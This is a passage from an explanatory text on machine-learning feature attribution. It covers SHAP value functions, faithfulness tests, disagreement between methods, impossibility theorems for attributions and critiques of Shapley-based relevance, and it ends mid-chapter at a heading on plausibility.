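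Another objection applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score, whatever its value. For example, with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues link this to the additivity axiom in Shapley's original theorem, which suits models that add up separate effects. But symmetry and local accuracy already force the equal split here, because replacing either feature with its average of 0 makes the product 0. The example is therefore a better argument against using the average as the reference than against additivity.

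The rest of their case concerns what people need explanations for. Drawing on the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, they list three purposes: respecting a person's dignity by giving her reasons, showing her how to get a different result, and letting people judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

For the first purpose, they argue, people want a contrastive explanation, but the average that SHAP uses for comparison may not be a possible outcome. The copied-variable model, for example, can output 0 or 1 but never its average of 0.5. Each score also blends many comparisons, while people pick out the ones that matter. In their example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. Shapley values would divide the credit among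 all three.

For the second purpose, they describe a model with one feature that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's score is +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower her output. This is a fair criticism of people who use the scores as advice, but the score is still correct, since her x did put her 2 points above average.

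On the third purpose, Kumar and colleagues rely on other researchers' studies. In one, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another, managers declared a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuition. These findings concern how people use the scores, which better training or clearer displays might change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their human-centred criticisms also apply to other explanation methods.

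Chen and colleagues replied that having two value functions isn't a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right setting. This reasonably answers the catch-22, provided analysts say which question they are asking. It doesn't address the objections about multiplication or human purposes, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a value function.

### Choosing a value function in 2025 and 2026

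Marginal values are the most common choice in practice, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use them by default. The version of TreeSHAP described earlier is still available as an option. Conditional values are also harder to check. *Semiparametric Inference* names two software packages that estimate them, but neither provides confidence intervals that have been proven reliable. The paper aims to provide such intervals.

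Researchers still disagree about the principle. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) prefers conditional values for systems that learn by trial and error, because the marginal rule may depend on how such a system would act in a situation that can't arise. It also plays down the main advantage of marginal values because most learned models use every feature at least a little. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares several causal variants, including some that credit the links between features instead of the features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring importance requires causal context.

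Authors have begun to state which value function they use. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) states that it uses marginal values and lists the alternatives to which its results would also apply. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions along with the scores. Few of the people who receive these scores will see a checklist. If a SHAP chart from recent software comes without a note, the safest guess is that its values are marginal. A zero on such a chart doesn't mean that the feature is unrelated to the outcome. The model may even have used the feature, because in a linear model any feature with an average value scores zero.

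## Do attributions show what the model relies on?

The value function an analyst chooses defines what an attribution should measure, but the resulting number may still misdescribe the model. We can check attributions for the bank's scorecard because we know its weights. Compared with the average customer, the refused applicant lost 18 points through late payments and 7 through income, so a method that gives different numbers for that comparison is wrong. We have no such correct answer for a model built from several hundred decision trees or for a large neural network. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and every test has a weakness.

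### Deleting the top-ranked features

If a prediction depends on a feature, removing that feature should change the prediction. In a deletion test, a researcher replaces the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, runs the model again, and repeats this with the next feature. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking scores. An insertion test does the reverse, for example by starting with a blurred photograph and restoring the pixels in order of rank.

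The researcher has to choose the neutral value, and the choice affects the result. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall simply because the input is strange. The choice can also favour one method in advance, as it favoured marginal values in Chen and colleagues' test on loan applications.

A measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey of faithfulness tests, has the same problem. It is the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change in the model's output:

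infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is the amount removed from each feature, and I·φ multiplies each amount by the feature's attribution and adds the results. Which attributions score best depends partly on which removals the test uses. For example, the patient with a fever and a cough has a sickness score of 2. Removing either symptom alone raises the score to 5, so f(x) − f(x − I) is −3. Removing both lowers it to 0, a difference of 2. If the test removes one symptom at a time, the best attributions are −3 and −3. If it always removes both, the Shapley values of 1 and 1 are perfect, but so is any other pair that adds up to 2. If all three removals are equally likely, the best attributions are −⅓ each.

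Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the strange inputs by deleting the top features from all the data and training a new model on what remains. If accuracy falls much further than it does after random deletions, the ranking passes. The test takes a lot of computing, and it evaluates a different model from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose the original model relies entirely on the bank's own mark for past defaults, and the credit bureau's mark is an exact copy. After we delete the bank's mark, the new model will learn to use the bureau's and be just as accurate, so a correct ranking will fail the test.

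### Randomising the model

Another approach is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels, so these could memorise the training images but only guess at new ones.

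Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

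Integrated Gradients had mixed results. It averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. After several parts of the network were randomised, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the plus and minus signs no longer matched those in the original map. The outline survives partly because of the multiplication. If the reference image is black, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. Someone who saw only the map could easily think the network still recognised the bird.

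Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a procedure that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, respond to random weights. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entries for Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME. Kernel SHAP and LIME would probably pass easily, because they work from the model's outputs, which random weights change.

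### Planting a known signal

Researchers can also test an attribution method by adding a known signal to the data. In one test for text models, they insert a word that reveals the correct label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top. The confirmation matters because a model may ignore a signal in its data, as the sparse model did with some of the genes in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

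In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to programming prompts that left the language model's output exactly the same. They reasoned that a reliable attribution method should give this text almost no credit. Their own method, a version of SHAP that scores whole parts of a prompt instead of single words, did so. It also separated the added text from the rest of the prompt better than random scores or scores from a language model.

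However, an addition that leaves the output unchanged can still matter. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with a recent default and anyone who can't prove their income. If an applicant has already defaulted, lacking proof of income as well changes nothing, yet it would be enough for a refusal by itself. A method that gave the missing proof no credit would pass this kind of test and mislead the applicant.

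### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a well-known success for heatmaps. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. In a task that involved telling horses from cars, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the two classes, so the network seemed to be using the watermark as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such methods would highlight a watermark even when the network didn't rely on it.

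Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the answer. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 networks on each version.

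The networks trained on confounded images used the watermarks. Their chance of correctly telling a random dog from a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the test images had balanced watermarks. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 89% on every kind of test image.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without a watermark. For each image, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, ignoring signs. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever images the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained for networks trained on confounded or balanced images.

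| Method | Whether the test image had a watermark | Whether training was confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which doesn't use any network, also gave the area more weight when the watermark was there.

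A second study changed the brightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images scored 97% on similar ones but only 64% when brightness was no longer a clue. Four of the five methods gave brightness more credit in bright images and less in dark ones for every network, even those trained without brightness as a clue. Only Deconvolution did roughly what a user would hope, giving brightness extra credit in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the networks that had learned to use it.

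Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding in the watermark study, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels but the pictures stayed the same. The watermark got less credit than before under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and mostly under Integrated Gradients too, but it still got extra credit under Deconvolution and LRP-αβ. They conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much something stands out in the image, and much less what the network has learned.

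Some of this evidence can be read more charitably to the attribution methods. A network trained on balanced images may use the watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath. An attribution that gives the watermark weight would then be faithful, even though the watermark doesn't help tell cats from dogs. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on images that had one (87% on the balanced test images, compared with 90% on images without any), so the watermark did affect their outputs. Reversing the colours may also have changed what the attributions measured, because Integrated Gradients usually compares an image with one made up of zeros, and the reversal turns that reference image from black to white.

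Despite these points, heatmaps are still unreliable for finding shortcuts, because a developer who saw the watermark highlighted could hardly tell whether the network relied on it or had learned to ignore it. Clark and colleagues suspect that other successes have the same weakness. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a heatmap may find a lesion because it is conspicuous. To rule that out, researchers would need to test the method on signals that blend in.

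The study covers one type of network and uses the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues didn't control the cats and dogs in the images, which may sometimes have received more attribution than the watermark. They also didn't test Kernel SHAP or TreeSHAP on tables of data like the bank's, where it is less clear what would make a feature stand out.

### How often methods disagree

Since no test settles which method is right, many people run several and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They didn't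 mind if the numbers differed, because methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare only each method's top features. They are the share of features that appear in both lists, the share in the same position, the share with the same sign, and the share with the same position and sign. If one method ranks income, late payments and debts highest, and another ranks late payments, income and postcode highest, the lists share two of three features but have none in the same position. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

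They then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several kinds of data. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, would rate a person as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods agreed better on which five features were most important, but two random lists of five out of seven features would share 71% on average. On news articles, with words as features, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

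For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how people choose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, but chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, in only 7% of its pairs. In about a third of their answers, participants cited a method's theory or how recently it had been published, and in another third they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better.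 Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two would have measured faithfulness. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people often choose SHAP because of its reputation when they should decide based on evidence.

Benchmarking software now makes faithfulness easier to measure, but it doesn't settle which methods are faithful, because the measures can disagree. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness and Integrated Gradients on simplicity, while SHAP came closest to the phrases that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. Two of the four faithfulness measures used mild random changes instead of deleting whole words, because earlier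 work had found that deletion gave inaccurate results. The other two still drop or mask the top-ranked words. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method that ranked first on one measure of faithfulness often ranked last on another.

### Different questions or wrong answers?

Two explanations can rank variables differently even when both are exactly right. Suppose another applicant earns €20,000 and has one late payment. On the scorecard, one more late payment would lower his score by 12 points and another €1,000 of income would raise it by 1, so late payments rank first by gradient. But he scores 25 points lower than the average customer on income and only 6 lower on late payments, so income ranks first by contribution.

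Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found follows this division. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity to small changes, agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which measure something closer to a contribution. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly. Some disagreement also appeared for logistic regression, a simple model whose weights anyone can read, so the disagreement can't be entirely due to models being hard to read.

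Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks, and suggest that methods may make more errors, and different ones, as models become more complex. Curved relationships can also make methods disagree when none of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that outputs 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034. At that point, a method that measures slope will assign the feature almost no importance, while one that measures its contribution since x = 0 will attribute the whole rise to it.

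If two methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, with the same reference and the same value function, but disagree, at least one is wrong. Deep SHAP makes this kind of error when it gives different scores to two networks that produce the same outputs. An analyst can find such errors by comparing a fast method with an exact calculation on a model small enough to allow one. Krishna and colleagues ran all 128 combinations of the seven features in the COMPAS data, so sampling error can't explain why Kernel SHAP differed from the other methods there.

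### Explanations that change too easily

Sampling does cause errors elsewhere, because LIME and Kernel SHAP usually try only a random selection of the possible variants of a case. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore give different scores. A larger sample reduces this error. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 samples on a credit dataset with 20 features, which have more than a million combinations, because further sampling no longer changed the scores much. Scores that have settled can still be misleading, because LIME's scores depend on how it weights the variants, regardless of sample size.

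Attribution scores can also change when the case changes slightly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which methods that alter inputs, such as LIME, explained similar cases less consistently than gradient methods did. The usual measure is the largest change in the attributions across inputs within a set distance of the original.

This kind of instability is not always an error. If a decision tree treats incomes below €40,000 differently, applicants who earn €39,900 and €40,100 may need quite different explanations, even if that seems odd to them. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since an explanation that was the same for everyone would be perfectly stable. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Yeh and colleagues that averaging attributions over nearby inputs makes them more stable and, under certain conditions,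 no less faithful by the infidelity measure. But an applicant just below the threshold wants to know about her own case, and the average also reflects cases on the other side of the threshold.

### Stating the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution methods by arguing that the methods often disagree for legitimate reasons. They trace the differences to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the case, the variants that count as nearby, and the quantity that a method passes back through a network. Until someone has made these choices, they say, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct. They cite work in which Integrated Gradients, applied to the same model and the same case, gave most features the opposite sign when the reference changed from zero to the average. They count this as a failure only if researchers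 leave the reference unstated or present the result as the only possible one. Their reporting checklist is meant to prevent both.

This is a good answer to much of what Krishna and colleagues found, as the two lists for the applicant who earns €20,000 show. It doesn't apply to sampling errors, or to a map that stays the same after its network has lost everything it learned. Disclosure also wouldn't have helped the developer looking at the watermark, who could have known every LRP setting and still not known whether the network used a shortcut.

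*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. In the watermark study, all five methods assigned extra importance to the watermark under the normal colour coding, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, but SHAP may rank income first while a gradient method ranks late payments first. Stating each method's assumptions would explain the difference, but the lender would still have to decide which method identifies the kind of reason the law requires.

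## What can a list of contributions not tell us, even in principle?

Even if the lender chooses SHAP, states every assumption and calculates the scores without error, some questions about the model will remain open. This is because models that behave very differently can have exactly the same scores.

Take two models, f and g, with a single input x that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
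|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of f | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Output of g | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At x = 2 both models output 3, which is 1 above their average. Because x is the only feature, the whole difference is attributed to it, so its attribution is +1 in both models. But moving to x = 3 raises the output of f to 4 and drops the output of g to 0. Someone who knows only the prediction and the +1 can't tell which model produced them, so she can't tell whether raising x would help her.

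The attribution at an input can also change when f's outputs near that input stay the same. If f output 10 instead of 0 at x = 0, and its outputs at 1, 2 and 3 were unchanged, its average would be 4 and the attribution at x = 2 would be −1.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the local accuracy axiom again, which requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average output. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate parts, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its part were the whole model. SHAP with marginal values has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models.

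The theorem also requires a rich enough class of possible models. For any local behaviour the user asks about, the class must include models that behave that way near x and consist of straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class. Some of the data used for the average must also lie outside the neighbourhood of x.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell one local behaviour from another. Suppose a user has a rule that answers "rising" with probability p when the score is +1, and "falling" otherwise. For f the rule is right with probability p, and for g with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1, which is what she would get by tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues write the general result as

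specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance among all models with the second.

The proof works like the change to f at x = 0. We can choose any behaviour near x and any score. With one feature, the score is the prediction minus the average, so we can change the model far from x until the average gives the score we chose. We can therefore give the same score to a model that rises near x and one that falls. With many features, we build the model as a sum of such parts, and by linearity each part keeps its score. The same construction works for a model that ignores small changes in x and one that responds to them, so we can't tell those apart from the scores either.

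This worst-case result shows that the rule will fail for some model in the class, but trained models might rarely be of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over a very simple class of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that at x = 1, under certain conditions on the data, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose n is 2, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The score is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

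They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The gradient's success is unsurprising, since it is always right when the change is small enough.

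Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. SHAP satisfies the axioms, and two methods could agree on every score and still leave the user guessing.

### Why people read the score as a forecast

We can't infer from a score of +1 for x that more x would raise the output further, though it's easy to read the score that way. Published descriptions encourage this reading. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains its Shapley values by saying, "Positive attribution means that the feature generally increases the output of the model", but one score for one patient can't show what the feature generally does.

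Linear models probably encourage the mistake too. On the bank's scorecard, earning €7,000 more would give the refused applicant back exactly the 7 points she lost because of her income. People who learn what a contribution is from an example like this have no reason to separate the two questions. The way people judge causes may also encourage the mistake. If they do it by imagining that things had gone differently, they will take a statement about what a feature contributed as a statement about what would happen without it.

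A feature can score zero because its effects cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that made this inference. In it, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares patients' risk of dying.

### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

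Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, arguing that SHAP can give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to provably relevant ones. Marques-Silva (2023) offers a simpler argument for the same conclusion in *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

One definition of relevance is based on logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in this case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if we removed any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

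A simplified version of one of their decision trees, with invented numbers, shows how SHAP can conflict with this definition. A college uses the tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will join. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 6 if they study arts and 0 if they study humanities or science. Half of the students are honours students, and the three fields are equally common in both groups.

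The tree predicts 1 for every honours student, whatever she studies, and 0 for science students outside the honours programme. Honours status is therefore the only feature relevant to its prediction of 1 for an honours student in science.

| What we know | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| Honours student | 1 |
| Science student | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Her honours status adds −0.5 if it comes first and +0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Her field adds −1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. SHAP therefore gives no credit to her honours status, which settled the prediction, and all of it to her field, which made no difference once her honours status was known.

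The scores also depend on students unlike her. If the tree predicted 2 activities instead of 6 for arts students outside the honours programme, honours status would get about +0.33 and her field −0.17. The ranking would reverse, even though the tree's predictions for honours students would stay the same. This happens because SHAP counts what each fact adds when we don't yet know the others, and uses the size of the outputs. A prediction of 6 shifts the average more than a prediction of 2, while under the logical definition both count only as different from 1.

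A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and average contribution are different questions. The scores correctly explain why the prediction is 0.5 below the average of 1.5. Learning that someone studies science lowers the expected number of activities, and learning that she is an honours student can raise or lower it. The Shapley axioms don't guarantee that the scores will track sufficiency.

This reply is right about the arithmetic, but a defender who accepts it can't also present the scores as a general measure of which features mattered. Most people who ask why the tree predicted 1 would want to hear about honours status, and a chart that gives it a score of zero would mislead them.

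Logical relevance also has weaknesses as a measure of importance. It doesn't distinguish a feature that often changes the prediction from one that changes it only for a single strange combination of inputs. In a model with hundreds of trees that outputs an exact probability of default, almost every feature would probably be relevant. Logical relevance is more useful for yes-or-no decisions. The applicant whose recent default and missing proof of income were each enough for a refusal would get two abductive explanations, one for each problem, so she would know that fixing only one problem won't get her the loan.

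"Irrelevant" can also mean that a variable has no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, although the second alone contains no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to such variables, called suppressors. This is right for someone auditing the model, since it does use the second sensor, but it could mislead a scientist looking for variables linked to the signal.

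### Proposed repairs

One fix keeps the Shapley value but changes the quantity it divides among the features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) is part of the same effort to correct the scores. A simple combination uses a value function that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the college example, honours status then gets a score of 1 and the student's field gets 0.

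This works for any model. Every sufficient set contains an abductive explanation, and no abductive explanation includes an irrelevant feature, so removing an irrelevant feature from a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. An irrelevant feature is therefore a null player and scores zero, while every relevant feature scores above zero. So the fault that Huang and Marques-Silva found comes from the usual value functions, not from averaging over orders.

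The corrected scores are harder to calculate, because we have to prove that no combination of the other features would change the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva think efficient algorithms for exact scores are unlikely to exist even for some restricted classes of models. The scores also discard information, since a set of facts that makes the prediction 99% certain counts no more than a set that gives no information about it.

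*Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) abandons the Shapley value. Its goal is to choose which features to keep in a smaller model, so its value function measures how well a model performs with only some of the features. In its example, features 2 and 3 are near-duplicates, and either one alone, or both together, gives a performance of 7. Feature 1 alone gives 0, but with either or both of the others it gives 10. The Shapley values are 2 for feature 1 and 4 for each of the others. A developer who kept the two highest-scoring features would therefore keep the near-duplicates and get 7, although feature 1 with either of them would give 10.

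Their alternative, the lex-cel ranking, sorts all combinations by performance and counts how often each feature appears in the best group. It uses the next group only to break ties. Three combinations reach 10, and feature 1 ranks first because it is in all three while the others are in two each. Gourvès and colleagues show that lex-cel is the only ranking that meets four conditions. It must treat interchangeable features alike, and it must rank a feature above another that never does better and sometimes does worse. When it compares two features, it must consider only the order of the combinations that contain exactly one of them, whatever their size. If it ranks one feature strictly above another, splitting the worst group into finer grades must not change that.

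In its developers' own experiments, lex-cel chose better features than SHAP in most cases, but it became slow with many features because it checks every combination. These results come from a three-page abstract, so other researchers will need to confirm them. Lex-cel also ignores how large the differences between combinations are. If the best combinations reached 7.001 instead of 10, feature 1 would still rank first. Because lex-cel ranks features by how well models perform, it doesn't address the complaint about logical relevance.

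### How much can an explanation rule out?

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether scores can answer particular questions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation gives us any substantial information about a model.

They imagine someone who knows what class of models the developer used and what the model predicted for one case. Many models in the class would have made that prediction. An explanation rules some of them out, and it is informative if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure complexity by how well a set of models F can fit random labels:

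Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn cases, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This quantity is the Rademacher complexity. If it is as high after the explanation as before, the explanation hasn't narrowed down how the model might treat a random sample of other cases.

By this definition, SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that match hers exactly on at least one feature. Given a random sample of cases, one can therefore build a deep enough tree that puts each case in its own tiny region and gives it any output, while choosing the outputs elsewhere to keep her scores the same. The scores are still uninformative when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, if those trees can have unlimited depth. SHAP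 then correctly reports what income contributes at €38,000, but this places no limit on what income contributes at €38,001.

Similar results hold for gradients on the class of all differentiable functions, and for counterfactual explanations that only give another input with a different outcome. The results for SHAP assume marginal values, outputs within fixed limits, and continuous data in which two cases have zero probability of matching exactly. Günther and colleagues also assume that the explanations are calculated perfectly, so better software would not remove these limits.

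The paper's title is stronger than its theorems. SHAP scores are informative for trees with any fixed depth limit, even 50, though few people would call a tree that deep simple. The proof for that limit uses samples of at least 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion, and an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how much an explanation reveals. Their results therefore only separate explanations that reveal nothing in this sense from those that reveal something, which might still be too little to be useful.

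The definition also concerns what an explanation reveals about other cases. A borrower might object that she only wants to know about her own. Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can judge an explanation method one case at a time, and that these methods all probe the model on other inputs anyway. This is a good reason for an auditor to care about their result, but a less convincing reason to dismiss a true statement about one refusal. The mathematics therefore doesn't fully support their doubt that current methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act.

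### Smaller questions with definite answers

The same theorems show that explanations would be more useful if a developer restricted the model or proved that its slope never changes quickly. A gradient would then give information about nearby cases too. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole model.

An explanation can also cover a region instead of a point. For example, the bank's scorecard refuses everyone who has paid late at least twice and earns less than €44,000. A rule like this is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if it has no exceptions, but not if it holds for only 95% of the people it covers. Counterfactual explanations improve in the same way if they guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision, though the usual software only searches for some nearby change that works.

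The most direct solution is to run the model on the inputs in question. Running f and g once more, at x = 3, shows which is which. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed in a harder case, where someone wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this method works best for narrow questions.

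If the refused applicant asks whether one fewer late payment would have got her the loan, the bank can change that entry, run the model once and tell her. The American rule on principal reasons is harder to apply this way, because someone first has to define "principal". A lender might define the principal reason as the fact that raises her score the most when replaced with a typical accepted applicant's value. Other definitions are possible, but once the lender has chosen one, it can test the answer on the model.

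## Is an explanation that looks right more likely to be right?

A bank can check an explanation by running its model again, but the applicant who receives it can usually only judge whether it makes sense. Researchers often rely on the same standard, which they call plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their explanations numerically, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion. For images, this usually means comparing a heatmap with an area that a person has marked, for example by calculating how much of the highlighting falls inside a tumour.

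### The case for plausible explanations

People have to be able to understand an explanation. Jin and colleagues discuss, for example, a network that decides whether a photograph shows a bee or a fly. If its heatmap covers the parts of the insect that a person would look at, people can supply the rest of the reasoning themselves, but they can't tell what the network responded to if the heatmap covers a patch with no obvious meaning. A caption saying that the network used the flower next to the bee would make an implausible explanation just as easy to understand as a plausible one.

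Comparing an explanation with what we already know can also expose faults, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with two models that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. One had learned partly from author names and message headers. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but only 57% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The other had learned from posts without many of these clues, and it classified 89% of the test posts and 69% of the web pages correctly. The test scores favored the first model, but Mechanical Turk workers who compared explanations of a few posts from both models mostly chose the second, which did better on the websites.

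Other workers then marked words that the worse model shouldn't be using. Deleting these words over three rounds, which took about 11 minutes, produced a model that did much better on the websites. The workers weren't experts in machine learning, but they knew that an author's name or a message header has little to do with religion.

### A surprise has two possible causes

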